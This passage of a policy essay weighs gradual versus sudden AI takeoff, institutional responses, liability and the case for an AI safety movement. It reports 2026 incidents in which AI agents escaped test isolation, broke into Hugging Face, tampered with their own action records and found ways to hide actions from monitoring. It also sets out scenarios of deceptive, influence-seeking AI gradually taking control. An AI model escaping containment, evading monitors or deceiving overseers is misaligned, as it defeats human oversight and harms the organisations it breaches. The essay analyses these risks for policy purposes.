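The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a much fuller case for relying on ordinary institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organisations take a long time to put inventions to use. They expect people to stay in control mainly because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business, and they think regulation should cover the cases where that incentive is too weak.

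Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets don't always produce safety. American steamboat companies, mines, meatpackers and clothing factories once competed by neglecting safety, since the harm fell on workers and customers, who could not easily judge the danger. These races ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of the harm. They think self-driving cars show a healthier pattern. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise moved faster, had worse results and fell behind after losing its licence, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

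Four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample, and a car crash is fairly easy to trace to the car's manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media turned out differently. Researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation systems do, the companies arguably neglected safety, and regulators acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. An AI that slowly weakened people's control over institutions would probably resemble social media, because no single company would clearly be to blame.

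Markets and regulators alone did not make the older industries safer. After a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers in 1911, unions and reformers campaigned for stricter laws. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want the AI safety community to "keep up the pressure on policymakers" so that governments do not sacrifice safety in a race to adopt AI. So even a normal technology may need a movement, though perhaps one more like a labour or consumer campaign. But the factory laws came after many deaths, so they offer little reassurance about a failure that nobody could undo.

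Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They argue that an AI with dangerous habits would fail at small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

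The robot example is a good answer to the fear that AI will take instructions too literally, but not to the fear of deception, since a deceptive AI would behave well in small jobs to get larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by inspecting an AI's internal workings and using other AI to help catch it. That may be true, but it depends on research that is far from finished. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which includes several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, rejects the whole category of speculative risks, arguing that people should not label a risk speculative and then give it low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection. Astronomers could resolve the uncertainty because they were already looking for asteroids, and someone has to pay for the equivalent research on AI. Narayanan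 and Kapoor do want governments to fund more of it.

They also warn that a safety movement could do harm. They favour *resilience*, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, over *nonproliferation*, limiting who can have powerful AI. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, a single flaw can affect everyone who depends on them, and hospitals or small firms may lack good tools to defend themselves. Open models spread those tools widely but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. A movement that won strict limits because it feared superintelligence could therefore make things worse if superintelligence never came.

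### Common ground

The disagreement was narrower than it first appeared. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists views that Kapoor and Narayanan share with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*. The five agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. They would keep current AI from controlling critical systems, and they want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

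Both sides also say what would count against the normal view. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy it within a decade. They doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because AI needs experience in the real world, but they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieve such self-improvement. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled makes the condition they named look less remote than when they wrote, but it does not refute them, since it concerns progress inside a company and they are mostly concerned with use outside it.

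Governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor called the policy response underwhelming and said they had seen no concrete action by the US federal government, even on measures that both camps support. They still prefer repairing ordinary policymaking to using emergency powers, because emergency powers restrict people who have done nothing wrong and tend to expand with each new technology.

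One difficulty with the claim that institutions will cope by themselves is that resilience requires legislators, agencies, schools, hospitals and power companies to act before they suffer harm. They all have other priorities, and few of their employees are responsible for thinking about AI catastrophes. A movement can keep asking for agreed measures even when no accident is in the news.

### How the arguments shifted

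Others argue that gradual progress could itself end in disaster. By 2019, it had become unclear which arguments supported which conclusions, and Tom Adamczewski, formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to sort them out in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). He begins with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which focused on alignment, assumed that AI would improve in a discontinuous jump, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely.

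According to Adamczewski, the jump supports three steps in that argument. It lets one AI gain a decisive strategic advantage, it prevents people from solving alignment by trial and error, and it makes a "treacherous turn" likely, in which an AI that has seemed friendly suddenly attacks. Without a jump, people would presumably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

Christiano and AI Impacts founder Katja Grace no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities but were still concerned about alignment. They argued that if companies deploy misaligned AI throughout the economy, human values will gradually lose their influence. Other people worried about misuse of AI, war between great powers, or competition that destroys things people value. Adamczewski found that these risks did not depend on a jump but were rarely existential in scale. He also found that the newer arguments were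 generally less detailed than the older argument based on a jump.

Shah's summary of the essay clarifies how Bostrom's argument differs from Christiano's. One AI can take over alone only if it is far more capable than the next-best AI, but AI in general only needs to be far more capable than people for humanity to lose control to it. A gradual takeoff with many competing companies can make a large gap between AIs unlikely and still produce a large gap between AI and people.

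Shah, despite his optimism, was not satisfied with the objection that people could correct misaligned AI while it was still weak. Even if people notice the problem early, he wrote, it may be hard to fix, and the AI may be "aligned enough" to remain useful. He did expect humanity to manage, but mostly from general faith in its ability to solve problems, and he had no good account of how. He did his own work simply because AI would have a large impact and it was worth trying to make that impact good.

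Another reader was confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, but less sure about anything faster. In the scenario this reader imagined, accidents get worse over decades, and each one starts a political fight. Some countries ban the research, while others speed it up in the hope that smarter AI will help with alignment. Eventually, one accident is too large to survive. The scenario shows that noticing a problem is not enough, although the reader assumes that alignment stays very hard for decades.

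### Losing control through useful steps

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is the best-known description of a disaster without foom. Christiano described two slower processes, which could happen together. He thought AI would probably not take its makers by surprise and quickly overpower everyone.

In one scenario, AI becomes very good at goals that people can measure and much less good at what they really want. For instance, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. An AI that a police force rewards for low crime figures might learn to hide failures, suppress complaints and make citizens feel safer than they are. At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. As institutions become more complex, they need AI to help with the corrections too, and that AI also works towards something easy to measure.

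There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a while and the AI's influence looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

In the other process, some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Training would not necessarily remove them, because performing well is an excellent way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often such systems would arise. He found it somewhat reassuring that training changes successful systems a little at a time, so an AI might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking power. But if influence-seeking systems did spread, they would behave well as long as that served them. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might cause many of them to fail at once, leaving people unable to recover.

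He also thought people might not get a useful warning, because if companies are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones before the disaster. This is a problem for both Shah's and Hanson's arguments, because better ordinary correction leaves fewer near misses to alarm researchers or help insurers set premiums.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why the process would become hard to reverse. He said that once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, the AI can easily stop them from taking it back, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI, would not want them to. A fast takeoff would make this worse, but in *What failure looks like* he wrote that he was scared even if people had several years. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected the same basic problems to occur inside one laboratory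 instead of across the world.

A calculation shows how sensible decisions could add up to this result. Suppose that each time a company hands a task to AI, its output rises by 2 percent and people's ability to take back control falls by 1 percent. Each step looks worthwhile. After 100 steps, the company produces about seven times as much, but people's ability to take back control is only 37 percent of what it was. A company that refused every step would produce about a seventh as much as competitors that took them all.

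The numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the assumption that delegation is profitable even when it weakens control. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work, and they think the danger of ceding too much control will naturally restrain companies. They are probably right where mistakes quickly cost the company money. Christiano worries about mistakes that don't affect a company's profits, or that increase them.

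Employees, insurers and regulators would struggle with a failure like this. Employees see mostly their own company's systems. An insurer needs an identifiable loss and someone to claim for it. Regulators rely on complaints, accident reports and other figures that AI might learn to improve without improving the conditions they are meant to measure. A movement can study the whole process and look for early signs that people are losing the ability to reverse it. But it may judge its own success by papers, donations and laws passed, which are also easy to measure. And if every step in the process is profitable, describing the danger will not stop anyone, so the movement would have to win binding rules.

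### Harms that fall on others

Companies may also neglect a danger that everyone can see, because they would bear only part of the harm. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an *externality*. Shah told AI Impacts that he did not expect developers to race ahead with no thought for safety, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. This is a reasonable point about reckless racing, but a company's leaders could still gain enormous wealth and fame by taking a small risk. If a chief executive accepted a 1 percent chance of extinction, eight billion other people would face it too, and most of them would get far less of the reward.

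For disasters short of extinction, bankruptcy limits what an AI company can lose. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI that kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to avoid making the disaster worse.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of such a disaster, and each death counts as a loss of $10 million. The disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 billion. But the owners can lose only the company, which makes their own expected loss $1 billion. A safety measure that cost $5 billion and halved the risk would save society $50 billion on average, but the owners would lose money by adopting it because it would save them only $500 million.

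Large penalties for smaller accidents could change this. Suppose near misses are ten times as likely as the disaster, the same safety measure halves both risks, and a court can take the whole company after a near miss. The owners then also expect to lose $10 billion from near misses. The measure saves them another $5 billion, which makes it just worth buying. If near misses are no more common than disasters, the measure saves them only $1 billion in total, and they still won't buy it.

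Existing law seldom imposes penalties on this scale. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that courts want to see malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages (damages beyond compensation), and that they hesitate to award a large multiple of the harm. It argues that courts or legislators could relax these limits for risks too large to insure.

Each company also has a reason to spend less on safety research than the companies would collectively want. A company that finds a better way to detect deception pays the full cost of the work, but its competitors may be able to copy the method.

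A movement can raise money for research that every company can use, and it can campaign for liability and regulation on behalf of people who are not customers or shareholders of any AI company. Governments could fund the research and pass the laws without a movement. The externality argument, which applies at any takeoff speed, therefore supports a movement as a substitute for policies that do not yet exist, and it should weaken as governments adopt them.

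### Keeping the conclusion while the arguments change

People once justified AI safety work by the danger of foom and now justify it by gradual loss of control, war or careless companies. Because the conclusion has stayed the same while the reasons changed, sceptics may suspect that it came first. People who have built careers and organisations around a cause have an obvious motive to find new reasons for it.

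The apparent change in the movement is partly a change in its membership. One reader of Adamczewski pointed out that some people in 2010 surely already thought misuse was the main danger, but the community did not yet count them as members. Christiano never relied on foom, so he did not need a new argument when it lost favour. Another reader thought many people who worried about a jump had always considered it less than 50 percent likely, perhaps very unlikely, but still worth preparing for. They would not have to abandon their work just because the odds fell somewhat.

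A person can also honestly hold several arguments for the same conclusion, but losing one of them should make her less confident. Suppose she gives foom a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, gradual loss of control 5 percent, and misuse or war another 5 percent. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 19 percent. If she then lowers foom to 2 percent, the total should fall to about 12 percent. She is right to stay worried, but she needs new evidence for one of the other dangers if she still says 19 percent.

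The arguments are not fully independent either. The foom scenario and Christiano's gradual failure both assume that AI will have the wrong goals, so a discovery that alignment is easy would weaken both. The risk of misuse does not depend on that assumption, and an AI that did exactly what its user wanted could be even more useful to a terrorist.

The charge of motivated reasoning is strongest when people change their argument without changing what they recommend. The danger of war between great powers is a reason for diplomacy and limits on military AI, but it does little to justify research on the goals of a superintelligence. Someone who cites that danger to defend the same research budget has kept a conclusion that the new argument doesn't adequately support. Adamczewski wanted people to say which arguments actually motivated them, partly because different arguments favour different work.

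Sceptics should face the same test. Hanson has kept advising people to wait even though his predictions about how AI would be built failed. Narayanan and Kapoor have at least named developments that would count against their view. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan also said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026. In any case, even if everyone who repeated Christiano's account and the externality argument had a career to protect, that motive would not be evidence that either is false.

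### Takeoff and the kinds of movement

How much a gradual takeoff weakens the case for a separate movement depends on whether people can see failures in time and whether the responsible company bears the consequences. It also depends on whether "movement" means early research, a community with its own funding, or a campaign to halt AI development, which the table lists separately.

| Takeoff | Early research | Separate community | Campaign for a halt |
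|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and local (foom) | Very strong case, if the research applies to the AI people eventually build | Strong case, since waiting for visible harm would mean waiting too long | Strong case if alignment is far from ready, but a small team could evade a halt |
| Sudden, with several close competitors | Very strong case, for the same reason | Strong case, since competition leaves each company less time and money for safety | Strong case if alignment is far from ready, but all the leading developers must comply |
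| Gradual, with visible failures that companies pay for | Useful, though companies would do much of it | Weak case, mainly to watch for neglected problems | Weak case, since people can correct mistakes at lower cost |
| Gradual, with hidden failures or harm to outsiders | Strong case, especially for research on deception and loss of control | Strong case until liability, regulation and public funding replace it | Depends on whether narrower rules would work and how long people can still reverse course |

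## How companies and governments have responded to warnings

The case for a safety movement based on the risk of a sudden takeoff assumes that companies, courts and regulators act only after they see harm. For years, people could judge this assumption only by how institutions had handled other dangers, such as epidemics and nuclear accidents. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations. Companies and governments responded publicly, so people can work out how long each step took.

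### Smoke without an alarm

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky predicted that no event would ever make everyone agree that it was time to act. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent responded. When two actors in the room pretended not to care, only 10 percent did. Yudkowsky thought the students worried more about looking foolish than about being wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

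Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs, but he thought people would always be able to argue about what they meant. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, chess turned out to be easier to automate than many people had thought. Experts might also fail to see the danger coming. In 1939, Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before his own reactor produced one. Yudkowsky thought that as general AI drew near, it might become respectable to say it was ten or fifteen years away, but that others would still disagree.

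One reader compared the problem to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls before every roll, so even a correct forecast doesn't show when the 1 is about to come up. Another reader suggested that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. In that case, a fairly arbitrary sign could work for AI too, if institutions agreed on it beforehand and rehearsed what to do. Choosing a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, as MacAskill and Moorhouse propose, would be a first step.

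By 2021, Yudkowsky was instead worried that people can recognise an emergency and still respond badly. In his online exchange with Christiano, he gave Covid as an example. The world was alarmed, yet the US drug regulator kept to its leisurely pace and rich countries did not hurry to build more vaccine factories. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call it a fantasy that a large enough shock would bring the world to its senses. They still want people to organise now, to be ready to make use of a shock if one comes.

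People who expect a gradual takeoff usually hope that weaker AI will transform the world before general AI arrives, giving institutions a chance to learn from its failures. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* gives a reason to doubt that this will be enough. Governments learned some useful lessons from SARS, an earlier and less widespread epidemic, but did not apply them well to Covid, which people without symptoms could spread. General AI may differ from weaker AI in ways that matter just as much.

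Covid is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky than it first seems. Most institutions acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March 2020. That was too slow to stop a virus, but it would be quick in a takeoff that lasted years. A reply to Soares's post *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* lists cases in which governments did act on a danger. They include the repair of old computer programs before the year 2000 and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. According to the reply, the response to a danger depends largely on details such as whether it could affect decision-makers personally and whether they already have workable options.

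A reader of *Beyond fire alarms* objected that there is remarkably little evidence of people coordinating well before a disaster, and gave Chernobyl and climate change as counterexamples. The Y2K computer repairs are an exception, but they had a fixed deadline and a fault that any programmer could check. AI has no agreed deadline, and experts still dispute what the fault would look like.

### From July to December 2026

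The clearest warning came in July. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another, according to Chan and colleagues. The agents found a way to coordinate, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

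On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April. The public learned of the earliest case at least three months after it happened.

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's later account, describes a narrower pause that lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares models for release, though the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

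On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to ETV Bharat, he also wanted independent evaluators to work inside the leading companies, an idea Altman also supported. Employees made their own appeal in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

Eight days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI again paused training, this time of its most capable models, because one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training restarted on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not tell the public until 23 October, 22 days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

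During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown faults that let them escape from restricted environments, and the company fixed these before it resumed training. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

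The gradualists predicted part of this. AI too weak to take over the world failed visibly, and its makers found and fixed real faults. However, the September escape came only weeks after the August pause, so the first round of corrections was not enough. Building better barriers also does not reveal why the agents tried to get past them, and a company can become very good at containing its present models without learning how to give the next ones better goals.

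Congress moved more slowly. On 15 September, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed three AI proposals in the Senate, none with a timetable for a vote. Kennedy wanted a way to shut AI systems down, Josh Hawley had a safety bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. The same day, Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set out their ban and plans for a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

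On 29 September, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, in which the companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later regulation. On 4 December, the news agency still found no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

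The November elections may change this. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party group in the House that plans to investigate AI failures quickly and advise Congress on its response. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting her FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, though her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects bills on frontier safety but calls their scope and timing uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

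Some states had acted before the July attack. California passed a frontier AI transparency law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. These laws count against the strict claim that legislators never act before visible harm. Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what companies must measure.

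*The National Law Review* reports that an amendment to European Union law, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones companies' duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

Yudkowsky's 2017 prediction has only partly held up. Concern about AI no longer makes a person look foolish. In a September poll for the Associated Press, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and heads of the leading companies talk openly about catastrophe. But people who have seen the same incidents still disagree about what to do, with proposals ranging from a permanent ban to faster development. This disagreement fits his comparison with Covid better than his comparison with a fire alarm.

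### Measuring the delays

The table compares these delays with takeoffs of six months and five years. The delays run from the first known incident of each kind, which makes institutions look quicker to respond than they were, since people had been warning about AI for decades.

| From | To | Delay | Share of a six-month takeoff | Share of a five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack begins, 11 July | OpenAI links it to its own agents, 20 July | 9 days | 5% | 0.5% |
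| Hugging Face attack begins, 11 July | News of OpenAI's first training pause, 18 August | 38 days | 21% | 2% |
| Hugging Face attack begins, 11 July | Voluntary accord, 29 September | 80 days | 44% | 4% |
| Hugging Face attack begins, 11 July | Still no agreed federal bill, 4 December | 146 days so far | 80% | 8% |
| Anthropic's earliest break-in, April | Public disclosure, 30 July | 3 to 4 months | 50–67% | 5–7% |
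| New York passes its law, December 2025 | The law takes effect, 1 January 2027 | Just over 12 months | Over 200% | 21% |

If a six-month takeoff had begun on the day of the attack, it would end on 11 January 2027, about a week after the new Congress first meets. Legislators would have had no realistic chance to pass a law in response. In a five-year takeoff, they would have more than four and a half years from that first meeting.

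A longer takeoff also gives people more attempts to respond, which matters because the first response is often inadequate, as OpenAI's second escape showed. The voluntary agreement came 80 days after the attack. At that pace, a five-year takeoff would leave time for about 22 attempts, and a six-month takeoff would leave time for two.

At the pace Christiano thinks possible once AI research is fully automated, 80 days would bring more than four years' worth of ordinary progress. An agreement based on July's models could then be badly out of date before anyone signed it.

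Governments can move faster when they already have the legal power to act. On 29 October, *The New York Times* reported on links between Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to send restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later, it added Megaspeed to its list of restricted firms. Officials had been slower to act on their own suspicions before the matter became a public scandal. Commerce agents had already spent months investigating Megaspeed for smuggling before the department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025.

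A government that waits for a crisis before drafting a law will probably take many months to act. A government that already has the power to pause dangerous training, and a rule for when to use it, might take only days or weeks. The delays of 2026 are therefore good evidence about unprepared institutions but a poor guide to what prepared ones could do.

### The September paper

The day before the White House accord, Chan and colleagues, a group of more than 20 researchers whose model of self-improvement is described earlier, called on governments to make that kind of preparation. The group includes Hinton and Bengio, as well as senior industry figures such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Stan (2026), in *Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion*, notes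 that they wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their employers.

They conclude that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". Their reason is that progress would then outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. They give policymakers three priorities:

- **Find out what is happening inside AI companies.** Governments could require standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast models improve and how companies divide their spending between people and chips. Outside auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear power plants.
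- **Develop ways to steer and limit an explosion.** Companies might have to meet safety requirements before they continue, or keep within a limit on how much capabilities can rise in a given period. Governments could also prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres and to check that other countries are keeping an agreement.
- **Prepare society for the effects.** This includes emergency plans for a loss of control or mass unemployment, better defences against AI-designed diseases, and safeguards against officials who use AI to escape legal limits on their power.

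The events of 2026 give the strongest support to the first of these. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's break-ins months late and of OpenAI's restart three weeks late, and could not respond until then. Better reporting would be useful even if no intelligence explosion ever came. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm, but regulators and insurers would want to study such near misses.

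The second priority, a limit on how fast capabilities may rise, is harder to put into practice. Regulators would need a measure of capability they trust, and METR's figures for Anthropic varied widely depending on the method. Companies would also have a strong reason to make their models look weaker than they are.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and say that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an explosion. AI might surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman AI might have to wait for slow experiments, scarce materials and regulators. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse its power over AI research, for example by slowing down every company except one it favours.

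Several of the paper's authors work for companies that strict rules could protect from new competitors, which is a reason to look closely at how any rule treats smaller firms. Their employment does little to discredit the warning, because the rules would burden their own employers most.

### The case against slowing down

Trump opposes almost anything that might hold the industry back. He considers AI critical to competition with other countries and to the American stock market, and he has encouraged companies to police themselves. Several of his allies agree that American AI development must keep accelerating. Their position is reasonable if China would continue during an American pause, because the pause could give the lead to a government that the United States cannot inspect.

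Delay also harms people who would benefit from AI. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to be able to pace development, accept that rapid progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, a pause that delays it by six months would lead to 50,000 more deaths. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can reasonably oppose a pause for that reason.

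OpenAI paused twice without any law requiring it, which supports the case for self-policing. But the pauses were short, and a company decides for itself when such a pause ends. Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to slow down alone. Amodei published his essay during METR's study, which found that Anthropic was speeding up. This is not quite hypocrisy, because he had asked the whole industry to slow down. But it suggests that even a chief executive's public appeal has little effect on his own company while its rivals keep going.

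Christiano sees competition as a reason to pause some AI research. In an interview described in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If American companies later slowed down for safety, a rival country could use the stolen advances to race ahead. He thought better security would take at least months and possibly a year. Although he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, he was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people share his view. He also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, well above the 4 percent he had given in September for a loss of control.

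His argument should appeal to people who care mostly about national security, since it does not depend on any view about alignment. It is weaker if American companies would keep their lead even after a theft, or if foreign developers would soon make the same discoveries themselves.

In early December, a new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. A pause is a sensible response to the delays in the table, but Congress would first have to approve it, and it has not yet agreed on much milder measures.

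### Who produced the responses

The AI safety movement was already involved in many of these responses, so they do not clearly show that institutions would notice and correct the danger without a separate movement, as its doubters expected. Staff of METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack and later examined OpenAI's defences. When Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside companies, he named METR, which relies on donations, as a suitable one. Anthropic's founders and Christiano had also worried about safety for years.

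The events of 2026 therefore cannot show what would have happened without a safety movement, which is the situation Shah's optimistic estimate was about. OpenAI would surely have investigated the attack even without such a movement, since the attack had breached another company. It might have hired an ordinary security firm, which could have traced the break-in but would probably have had less practice studying why AI agents behave as they do.

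Some responses owe much less to the movement. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out who was behind it. Voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, and concern about power and water use was a major reason. Members of both parties want tighter controls on chip exports because they fear China. These measures may slow AI development in some places, but they do not require anyone to study whether an AI's goals are safe.

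The best available test would be to compare companies that employ many safety researchers with companies that employ few. But a company with few safety researchers is less likely to look for incidents or report them, so a lack of reported incidents might only mean that nobody had checked.
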